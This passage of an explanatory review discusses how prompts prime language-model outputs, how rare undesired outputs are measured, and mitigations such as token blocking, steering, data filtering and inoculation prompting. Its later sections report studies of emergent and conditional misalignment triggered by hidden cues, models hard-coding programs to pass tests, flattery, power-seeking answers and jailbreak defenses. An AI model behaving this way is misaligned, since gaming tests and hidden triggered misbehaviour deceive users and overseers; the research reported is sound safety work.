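The same study measured how often the model's outputs named the concept. None did with the ban, compared with 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention the concept and 48.3% when the prompt asked for it. According to the methods section, the analysis leaves out outputs in which the model broke the ban, which seems to explain the zero. It includes only 375 outputs with the direct ban, compared with 408 in each condition without a ban on the concept.

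If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the violation rate was 8.1%, which is close enough to the 10.0% without any mention that the difference could easily be chance. With the ban on flowers, the rate was 12.3%. So this experiment doesn't show that the ban made the model name the concept more often, but it also gives little evidence that the ban worked. The model included a white bear in fewer than half of its descriptions when the prompt asked for one, so it may not be following either instruction very well.

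Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how similar in meaning the remaining outputs were to the forbidden concept. The average similarity was 0.273 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, and a ban raised it to 0.285. The difference is statistically significant but small (d = 0.23). Asking for the concept raised the similarity about ten times as much. When the prompt banned self-harm, for example, outputs often turned to crisis management and safety planning. This resembles the semantic leakage that Gonen and colleagues found, where a detail in the prompt influences the answer.

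The direction of the drift depends on the baseline. Outputs were slightly less similar to the concept after a ban on it than after a ban on something unrelated (d = −0.26). But the unrelated ban had itself raised the similarity. Adding any "do not mention" sentence may change the output's style or length in a way that affects this measure.

The exclusion affects these comparisons too, because the analysis removed outputs that name the concept only where the concept was banned, and those outputs are probably the most similar to it. With them included, the drift compared with no mention would probably be larger than 0.23, and the reduction compared with an unrelated ban would be smaller or might disappear. A ban thus seems to leave a faint trace in the output, but its size isn't known. The words that Holtzman and West told models to keep secret left a much clearer trace in whole stories by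 the larger models.

### "Don't think about aquariums"

Researchers can avoid reading the concept straight from the prompt by looking at the network's vectors while the model writes about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, asked nine Claude models to write out a given sentence and told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote. Lindsey then measured how closely the vectors at the tokens of the written sentence matched a vector for the word. Because the sentence had nothing to do with the word, any match had to come through attention to the instruction.

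The match was stronger with "think" than with "don't think" in all the models. In most of them, "don't think" still produced a stronger match than the average for words that weren't in the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same order, with a requested concept most active, a forbidden one less active, and an absent one least active. The LessWrong forum post *internal state control is a general property of llms* reports a difference between "think" and "don't think" in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size.

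Lindsey also tried sentences that mention the word without an instruction about thinking, such as a remark that the user does or doesn't often think about it. Whether these sentences were positive or negative made much less difference than it did for instructions. So the models' vectors reflect the instruction as well as the word. But the baseline still uses words that aren't in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the match under "don't think" would occur with any mention of the word.

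The final layer matters most for the output because a word represented there could directly affect the choice of the next token. In older models, such as the Claude 3 family, the forbidden word was still detectable in that layer, but in newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.1, the match had returned to the baseline by then. A network can therefore represent a forbidden word internally with practically no effect on what it writes, so a high probe score alone doesn't show that the model is likely to write the word.

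### Which layers matter

At first sight the studies disagree about where in the network a ban succeeds or fails.

| Study | Model | What it measures | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rana | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Effect of the last position's vector on a one-word answer | 20 to 27 of 0 to 27 |
| Mann and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Effect of switching off an attention head | mainly 8 to 17 of 0 to 31 |
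| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Llama 3.1 8B | Whether a probe can detect the concept | all, from 0 |

The three methods would probably point to different layers even in the same network. A probe detects information anywhere it is present, even at the input. Switching off a head can disrupt any step that carries information about the forbidden word from the ban to the end of the prompt, and much of that may happen in the middle layers. Patching at the last position shows only the layers at which the information arrives there and affects the answer. Layers 0 to 17 may still contribute despite Rana's null result, because after an early swap the later layers can still read what the early layers stored at the positions of the ban.

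The findings are compatible with a sequence in which the word enters with the prompt, attention heads in the middle layers pass on information about it, and the last layers determine whether it reaches the output. But this account combines results from different models and tasks, and nobody has traced the whole sequence in a single network. Mann and colleagues' claim that the main decisions about forbidden words come early is the hardest to reconcile with this sequence, because the successes and failures in Rana's study looked the same until layer 22.

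### How far the evidence goes

Only Rana's experiment properly compares prompts that ban a word with prompts that don't mention it, and its results contradict the general claim that bans backfire. When the word was already the likely answer, forbidding it by name made the model much less likely to say it, although the model often said it anyway. The other two studies show that the forbidden word still affects the network, as expected when the word is in the context. Neither shows that the ban makes the model say the word more often.

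All three used models with at most 20 billion parameters, and none covers the case that probably matters most to developers, a word that would rarely have come up. Suppose a company's assistant names a certain competitor in one reply in 100,000, and the company adds that name to a list of banned words. The ban can lower the probability by at most 0.00001, but it could raise it by much more. An increase of 0.007, Rana's average for unlikely words, would make the name about 700 times as likely. There is no good reason to expect an increase that large, because Rana's prompts all led up to the forbidden word and most customers' questions don't lead up to a competitor's name. But an average change that looks negligible for one-word answers could still be a serious problem for a rare word.

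## How can one tell whether a context has raised the risk?

Suppose a broadband company tells its assistant never to mention a competitor called Telbrook, and wants to know whether the instruction has made the name more or less common in replies. The company has to run the same messages through the same model with and without the instruction, and compare how often the replies mention Telbrook. Transcripts from after the change aren't enough, because the name may have been just as common before, or more customers may have started asking about Telbrook. The same procedure applies to any suspected prime, such as a playful system prompt or a pasted document.

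### Defining the event and matching the contexts

The company should first define the undesired event precisely enough that two people would label the same replies the same way. "Mentions Telbrook" doesn't specify whether to count a misspelling, the phrase "the other big provider", or a reply that repeats the customer's question. The company should settle these cases before it sees any output, or it may end up adjusting the definition to fit the results.

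Next, it collects messages that resemble real use and builds several contexts around each one, which differ only in one sentence of the system prompt. The ban is "Never mention Telbrook." The other versions replace it with something else, in the same place:

| In place of the ban | What a comparison with the ban measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether adding the ban raises or lowers the rate |
| "Telbrook is a broadband provider." | The effect of forbidding the name rather than just stating it |
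| "Never mention Carrowby." (an unrelated name) | The effect of this name rather than of any ban |
| "Never mention blonrick." (a nonsense string) | The same, with a word that has no associations |
| A neutral sentence of the same length | The effect of the ban rather than of extra text |

Only a comparison with the same prompt without the ban shows whether the ban has raised the risk. Other comparisons help explain why. In Abram's dinner-party experiment, for example, the comparison with nonsense strings showed that the format of the examples had an effect of its own.

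The customers' messages must be identical in all versions, because small differences in wording can affect the risk more than the prime does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests from a safety benchmark 25 times each. The rewordings kept the meaning and didn't try to get round safeguards, but they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from one in a million to 19% with the riskiest of the 25 versions.

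A result from one message may not hold for the next, so the company needs to test many. A few risky messages will then dominate the average rate. The average rate is the right measure for predicting the number of incidents, but the average change in log-odds better shows how the prime affects a typical message.

### Scoring a fixed string

If the company has access to the model's probabilities, it can append a chosen string to each context, run the network once per context and multiply the probabilities of the string's tokens. This works as well for a probability of 10⁻¹² as for one of 0.5, and the comparison between contexts has no sampling error. Some numerical noise remains, as in Rana's repeated runs, so it's worth scoring each context twice.

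The weakness is that the score covers only one string at one position. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare three measures of whether a model gives out dangerous information. One is the probability of a fixed sentence that contains it. This takes a single run of the network but misses a sentence that gives the same facts in a different order. Another is the probability of the sentence's key word, given the sentence up to that point. It is just as cheap and usually much higher, but it assumes that the reply has already got that far. The third is the share of sampled replies that contain the key word anywhere, which is closest to what a developer wants to know and by far the most expensive. (It would also count a refusal that happened to use the word.)

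Sampling settings also matter, because an answer's score equals the chance of sampling it only at a temperature of 1, with no top-p cutoff and no repetition penalty. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked several early LLaMA models for random two-digit decimals between 0 and 1. They scored every possible answer after a fixed prompt, and separately had the models write ten numbers in a row. The scored distributions were generally closer to uniform than the written lists. The lists used software defaults that changed all three settings, and each number in a list became context for the next. A company that samples replies should therefore start each one from a fresh copy of the context and use the same settings as its product.

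For a single word, the company can combine scoring with sampling. It samples some replies, records the probability that the word comes next at every position, and adds up these probabilities for each reply. The average of these totals is an unbiased estimate of the number of mentions per reply, and it is above zero even if the word never appears in the sample. The estimate can still be far too low when nearly all mentions come from a few unusual conversations, like the one with the customer's voicemail transcript in an earlier section, and the sample contains none of them.

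### Sampling replies and classifying them

To catch paraphrases, the company can sample complete replies in every context and have a classifier label them, but this requires many replies. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five open chat models and compared one greedy answer per request (produced by choosing the most probable token at each step) with 10,000 sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
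|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests beyond about 1,000 samples each.

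Some of the "harmful" answers may be mistakes by the classifier. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's low figure suggests that the classifier does better than that, since even if every flag on Olmo's answers were a false alarm, the rate would be only about one in 50,000. That rate could explain much of Phi-4's 27%, but nowhere near all of Llama's 74%.

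False alarms are a bigger problem when the company compares contexts. Suppose Telbrook appears in 10 of every million replies without the ban and in 30 with it, and the classifier flags one harmless reply in 1,000. It will flag about 1,010 replies per million without the ban and 1,030 with it, so the threefold rise will look like a 2% rise, which could easily be due to chance. Someone has to read the flagged replies to remove the false alarms. The company should also check whether the classifier makes more mistakes in one context than in the other, since it may misclassify replies that contain many related words.

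### What zero cases can rule out

If an event has probability r in each reply, and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing none in n replies is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n × r)

If undesired output occurs at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is about exp(−n × r), which falls to 5% when n × r is 3. After n replies without a case, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 such replies the limit is 0.3%, so a service that sends 10 million replies could still produce up to 30,000 cases. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps too low to measure, but the test can't show that.

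| Replies without a case | 95% upper limit on the rate | Cases this allows in 10 million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Showing that a context has raised the rate of a rare output takes many samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the company needs about 24,000 replies in each context. For a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, it needs about 2.4 million in each. A few cases are weak evidence. If three cases turn up in equal numbers of replies with and without the ban, there is a one in eight probability that all three will be on the ban's side by chance alone. If no cases turn up without the ban, at least six must turn up with it to pass the usual two-sided 5% test.

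### Four errors in a published comparison

Rana's study of forbidden words used matched prompts, but its first version still had several errors, which Rana listed when correcting it. Four are easy to repeat.

One mistake in version 1 was to count some answers twice. It calculated the probability of the forbidden word by adding the probabilities of several spellings, including "Paris" and "Paris." with a full stop. But every answer that begins with "Paris." also begins with "Paris". If "Paris" has a probability of 0.6 and a full stop follows half the time, the sum is 0.9, and with more spellings it could exceed 1. Probabilities can be added this way only if the events exclude each other, so the corrected version checks where the word ends.

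Version 1 also left out the chat template, the set of markers that separate the system prompt and the turns of a conversation. Developers post-train chat models on text with these markers, and chat software inserts them automatically. Rana was therefore measuring the model in a kind of context that rarely occurs in use.

The statistical analysis wrongly treated all the sampled answers as independent, although 16 came from each prompt. If a model says "Paris" once despite the ban, it will probably do so again on the same prompt. Version 1's interval for the violation rate on the 916 prompts with the highest baseline probability, 43.5% to 49.1%, seems to allow for this. Treating their 14,656 answers as independent would give 45.5% to 47.1%. In effect, those answers contained about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. The interval for the slope of the curve relating violations to baseline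 probability was much narrower than the data justified. The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts, with all their answers, when calculating the interval.

The most serious error concerned priming. Version 1 classified 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) as priming and concluded that naming the forbidden word was the main risk factor. A failure counted as priming if the network attended more to the word than to "do not", or if the ban raised the word's probability. Rana hadn't checked how often successes showed the same signs. Based on the corrected figures in the previous section, the attention pattern has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so it is no evidence that a ban will fail. A rise in the word's probability is better evidence, with a ratio of 2.1, but it occurs in only about a quarter of the failures. The data therefore no longer support the claim that priming explains most of the failures.

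The violation rates changed much less. For words with the highest baseline probability, the rate was 46% in version 1 and 44% after the corrections. So a study's main behavioural result can be roughly right even when its explanation of the cause is wrong.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Plain sampling is impractical for rates far below one in a million, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each sample. One is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the event is more common and uses weights to correct for the difference. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 includes an angry transcript, and the assistant swears only in those conversations. The company tests 1,000 conversations, half of which include a transcript. Each conversation with a transcript gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. If the assistant swears in 100 of them, the estimated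 rate in ordinary use is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or 2 in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about 50,000 conversations to see one case. But if the assistant also swears in some kind of conversation that nobody thought to include, the estimate will be too low, and the results won't show that anything is missing.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often a model will give a particular token the highest logit. Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two or four layers, using eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of code. They chose tokens that had the highest logit between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and established the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

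*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* tests two importance sampling methods, which look for input tokens that raise the target's logit and sample them more often. It also tests quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which doesn't need an input that produces the target. QLD records the network's final internal vector for many inputs and splits each vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real vectors yield over four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. The estimate is valid if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

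Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD, and both did better than plain sampling. But many of the raw estimates were zero, and the error measure doesn't work with zeros, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. A developer who needs an estimate wouldn't have those rates.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and inputs with an error measure that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates were too high, especially for those tokens. They also added their own method, which treats a very rare event as a chain of more common ones. For instance, it splits a probability of one in a billion into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the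 method keeps the internal vectors that come closest to producing the target, copies them and varies the copies slightly.

The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, the new method did better than QLD on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophic output might therefore reasonably prefer QLD, while one who has to investigate every alarm might not. The new method makes its own assumption, that the internal vectors follow a fitted distribution, and some of its worst underestimates came from a poor fit in the tails.

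None of this transfers directly to a chat assistant. The models were tiny, the tokens of each input were random and independent of one another, and the event was a single token chosen at temperature zero. Wu and Hilton note that a developer worried about one token could filter it out.

Angell and colleagues came closer to real use by estimating how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed request under ordinary random sampling. They used activation steering to make a copy of the model more likely to give harmful answers, then sampled from that copy. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered process. With 500 to 1,000 samples, their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95%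 chance of including no harmful answers.

These figures hold only for rates that 10,000 samples can measure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one harmful answer on average, and the comparison left out requests that produced none. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and no experiment has confirmed them. The method also needs access to the model's weights, repeats the classifier's mistakes, and can miss kinds of harmful answer that the altered copy rarely gives. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single requests to models that answer without reasoning first. A company with access to the weights could still use the method to compare the same request in two contexts with much less computation.

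### Forecasting from a small test

A company also wants to know the risk from messages it hasn't tested. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure the probability that each test message brings out the behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest messages. Suppose the riskiest message in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of messages, the riskiest in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.002, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.017. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this pattern for many distributions, though not for all. Jones and colleagues estimate how fast the exponent shrinks from the ten riskiest test messages.

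The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 test messages to predict the highest probability of undesired output among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. For dangerous information, measured with fixed strings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so they tended to overestimate the risk.

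They also tried 100,000 system prompts for an assistant and forecast the highest probability that any of them would lead the model to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as an answer that increases its own power. The average error was 0.05 on the probability scale, but it was 0.14 when no prompt in the test had reached a probability of 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In a smaller experiment, they used sampled replies instead of fixed strings, and in 75% of cases they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

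The forecasts assume that the test messages and the later ones come from the same distribution. If customers later start pasting in forum threads and the test contained none, the forecasts could be far too low. They also extend to at most a thousand times as many messages as the test, and a large service handles far more. Because they are based on ten scores, another test set of the same size could produce noticeably different forecasts. To compare two system prompts, the company should make a forecast for each from the same customer messages.

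## What makes undesired output less likely?

If tests show that a context makes undesired output more likely, a developer can change the context, restrict the choice of tokens, alter the network's hidden states during generation, retrain the weights, or check the finished reply. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) compared the first three methods using the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word for others to guess and may not use the forbidden words on the card.

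### Forbidden words in Taboo

Candussio and colleagues copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game and had two open models write a description of at most 30 words for each card. The models were Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which can reason in text before it answers. A description was valid if it didn't contain the target, a forbidden word, or a word with the same root as a forbidden word.

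| Share of valid descriptions | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the forbidden words | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Forbidden words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words blocked as they appear | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Feature steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

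Listing the forbidden words in the prompt reduced the share of Gemma's descriptions that used one from 52.1% to 2.6%, so naming several words at once did far more good than harm. Gemma was likely to use these words without the list, and Rana also found that a ban helps most when the model is already likely to use the banned word. A Taboo card also leaves many good ways to comply, unlike Rana's one-word answers.

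When the prompt listed the forbidden words, reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's share of valid descriptions from 72.2% to 97.4%. Candussio and colleagues credit the reasoning, which is plausible because the model can draft a description and compare it with the list. But they also applied a repetition penalty only when the model reasoned. This penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already occurred, and the forbidden words probably occur in the reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from the penalty. Reasoning also takes more computation. The limit was 2,048 tokens with reasoning and 80 without.

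The list also made Gemma's descriptions less informative. Candussio and colleagues gave each description back to Gemma and checked whether the target's first token was among its ten most probable guesses. It was among them for 24.7% of the unrestricted descriptions, 17.5% of those written while the software blocked the forbidden tokens in advance, and 11.3% of those written with the list. Some loss is unavoidable because the forbidden words are the best clues, but the list caused a larger loss than blocking did. They suggest that a model with a list becomes too cautious and leaves out useful detail. A customer-service assistant with a long list of banned words might also become vague.

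### Saying what is wanted instead

Rana recommends telling a model what to write instead of naming what to avoid, but did not test this. The broadband company could replace "Never mention Telbrook" with "Refer to any other company as 'another provider'". The new instruction supplies an alternative and keeps the competitor's name out of the system prompt. It may also make the assistant talk about other providers more often, because "another provider" also primes that topic. The name still enters the context if the customer types it.

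Leaving unwanted words out of the prompt isn't enough when they are likely anyway, as the Taboo results without a list show. To work, a positive instruction has to make some alternative more likely than the unwanted word.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on flawed examples, such as programs written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. When they then used the models, adding a positively worded instruction such as "Write a general solution to the problem" worked less well than the change to training described below. They did not compare positive and negative wordings of the same instruction, so this result is only weak, indirect evidence about which wording is better.

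The company can test this advice by adding the positive instruction to the contexts in the previous section's comparison. The results so far suggest naming a word in the prompt if it is likely to come up, and trying a positive instruction first if it rarely would. However, a positive instruction can also affect replies that had no problem. For example, it might make the assistant refuse to name a company when the customer needs to know which one to call.

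### Examples alongside a safety instruction

Developers often put example exchanges in the system prompt too. The reasoning about two sources in an earlier section implies that examples of good behaviour should be evidence for a well-behaved source and so strengthen a safety instruction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found that such examples can also weaken it.

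One study tested two system prompts, one describing the assistant's role (a safe and helpful assistant) and the other its task (to give safe answers). It added three examples to each prompt, either ordinary questions and answers or refusals of harmful requests. On one benchmark of requests designed to get round safeguards, adding the examples changed the share of safe replies by between −13.2 and +4.5 percentage points with the role prompt, and between −21.2 and +4.7 with the task prompt.

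Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The evidence that they weaken task prompts is better. The average gain the paper reports for role prompts, about 2 points, leaves out the one model that reasons before answering, while the average losses for task prompts, 6.6 and 8.7 points, include it. If we count all five models, the average change for role prompts is +0.1 points with ordinary examples and −0.9 with refusals. Across four benchmarks, the average changes ranged from −0.6 to −4.0 points and varied widely between models.

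Their explanation is that examples draw attention away from a task instruction. But the role prompt was about as short as the task instruction and in the same place, so it should have lost attention too. They also tried only one wording of each prompt, so the difference may come from the wording. A developer therefore can't assume that adding good examples is safe, even when the examples are refusals. Examples also make every context longer, which takes more computation.

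### Blocking tokens

Software can give a token a probability of exactly zero by setting its logit to minus infinity before the softmax. The other probabilities then all grow by the same factor. In the first section's toy example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". Blocking it raises "the" from 0.33 to 0.59, "your" from 0.15 to 0.27 and "that" from 0.08 to 0.14.

Blocking doesn't change what the network computes from the context, so whatever made the blocked word likely also makes its synonyms likely. An assistant that can't produce "Telbrook" can still write "the other big provider" or misspell the name. The same happens in Taboo, where the aim is to convey the idea in other words. People who read the models' descriptions guessed the target for 24 of 63 descriptions (38.1%) when the software had blocked the forbidden words, and for 15 of 64 (23.4%) when the prompt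 had only listed them. The difference could be chance, and some descriptions written with blocking may have simply contained the answer. Still, blocking the most closely related words clearly did not keep the idea out of the text.

Blocking a word is also difficult because it may consist of several tokens that it shares with other words. Candussio and colleagues' first method took the root of each forbidden word and blocked every token that began with that root or matched its first letters. This removed an average of 469 of the vocabulary's 262,145 tokens per card. On one card it removed 2,171, because a forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the".

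Their other method lets the model write freely and checks each word once it is complete. If the word is forbidden, the software goes back to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position and continues from there. Common words remain available, but some computation has to be repeated.

Both methods had side effects. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b revealed the target in 17.5% of its descriptions when the software blocked words, compared with 3.1% when the prompt listed them. No prompt told it to avoid the target. In a product, the larger problem is losing legitimate uses of the word. For example, a customer who asks how to move a phone number from Telbrook needs an answer that contains the name.

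### Steering away from a concept

Activation steering could in principle reduce an idea as well as the words for it. Candussio and colleagues tried this on Gemma with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network described earlier that breaks an internal vector into features. For each forbidden word, they ran Gemma on a short sentence calling the word forbidden and picked the feature most active on that word. They then averaged the directions of the features for each card. At every step of writing, they pushed the vector at layer 29 of 34 away from that average. The writing prompt did not mention the forbidden words.

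Steering raised the share of valid descriptions from 34.0% to 55.7% and reduced the share containing a forbidden word from 52.1% to 31.4%. These modest gains probably overstate how well the method works. Of the steered descriptions that people read, 45% switched from Italian to another language, mostly English, French or Spanish. The automatic check searched for Italian roots, so it could have missed a forbidden idea expressed in English. Some descriptions were also wrong, such as the one for semolina, which described a small, hard bump on the skin.

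These results don't show that steering works badly in general, because they cover only one feature per word, one layer and one small model. The most active feature may not have been specific to the word, and Candussio and colleagues note that a feature can represent a concept clearly yet have little effect on the output. But the language switching shows a general problem with steering, since a direction inside the network rarely affects only one thing. When Bigelow and colleagues steered a model towards sadness, its ratings for anger rose too. Steering also requires access to the network's internal vectors, which companies that rent a model through an online service usually don't have.

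### Filtering the training data

A developer can also leave undesired text out of the training data. In the two-source example, if a filter removes 99% of the crude forum's text from the pretraining data, the forum's starting weight falls from 0.1% to about 0.001%, and the swear word becomes much rarer in contexts that give no hint of the forum. But each forum-like word in the context multiplies the forum's odds by five, so three more of them are enough to cancel the filter's effect.

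This arithmetic assumes that the network learns the forum's language equally well from a hundredth of the text. It may not, in which case filtering does something that reweighting the sources can't. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering pretraining data gives models safeguards that resist tampering (cited in Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025, another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*). Filtering is more promising for technical knowledge than for a single word, which a model can copy from the context even if it never saw the word in training.

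Filtering insults out of the pretraining data has drawbacks too. A model that has seen no insults may fail to recognise one in a customer's message, and the filter will also remove court reports, novels and advice for people who receive abuse. Correcting a mistake in the filter means repeating the pretraining.

Filtering fine-tuning data takes fewer resources, and OpenAI filtered its data for creature words after the goblin episode. Filtering works less well when the same examples contain wanted and unwanted behaviour, such as well-documented code with a security hole. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studied six such cases, where only 5% of the examples were free of the unwanted behaviour. Models trained only on that 5% learned much less of the wanted behaviour. Training for longer on those examples helped, but made the replies much worse.

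Training examples that a filter misses can affect a model in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a model only on code with security holes can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of such code and harmless conversations. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the researchers used the system prompt to ask for the answer as Python code.

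A related topic can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Fishing triggered misaligned answers only because of the recipes. So a model trained on data with most of the bad examples filtered out can pass the standard tests and still misbehave in some contexts.

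Developers can also add training examples instead of removing them. Qi and colleagues added replies that start badly and then turn into a refusal. The developer has to anticipate how replies might start badly, and a model trained this way might also break off a villain's speech in a novel.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed training examples and adds to each an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour. Developers hope the model will learn to misbehave only when told to, and will learn everything else in the examples as usual. They remove the instruction after training.

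Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish when answering other questions without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. They also added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code. This almost completely prevented the broader misbehaviour, and the models still learned the narrow task.

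Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation reduced unwanted behaviour in all four settings they tested: programs that cheat on tests, reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, flattery in mathematics help, and toxic replies on Reddit. In the programming setting, every training example contained a program hard-coded for one test case, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen 2 7B wrote correct programs more often after training than before. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the method also cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning where models had learned to cheat for reward.

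Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The gradient on that word's logit is proportional to one minus the probability, which falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training does much less to make Spanish more likely across all prompts. The capitals are still surprising, so the model learns them.

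In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best brought out the behaviour before training usually worked best during training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But some instructions worked on the Qwen 2 base model even though none made it cheat before training. Perhaps the model learned early in training to connect the instruction with cheating, and the instruction then had the same effect as in the other models.

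The unwanted behaviour can still appear in contexts that resemble the training instruction. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt while training it on five sets of bad advice. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. The high rate is not very surprising, because that prompt is an open request for malice. More surprisingly, Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could also bring out misalignment in models that they had inoculated while training them on insecure code.

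Negating a prompt doesn't reliably stop it from triggering undesired output. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger misbehaviour even when they had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same for inoculation at an intermediate training stage, with an invented token as the cue. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still triggered the behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. In a related test in that paper, prompts with cues from training had no effect until the researchers had fine-tuned the model on risky advice, so the fine-tuning had created the association.

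Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back by comparing the network's hidden states under each new prompt, just before the reply, with its average hidden state on the inoculated training examples. For misalignment, the rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of bad answers was 0.89 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a 14-billion-parameter one. The correlations were lower, at 0.67 and 0.51, when they compared the texts of the prompts instead. In a second test, where the unwanted behaviour was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for hidden states and slightly negative for text similarity. Text similarity was at a disadvantage in that test, because an instruction never to use capitals closely resembles one to always use them. Kwon and colleagues also chose the network layer with the best correlation, which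 favours their method. Even so, a developer who knows the inoculation prompt and has access to the weights could use hidden states to choose which contexts to test first.

### Dependence on the training prompt

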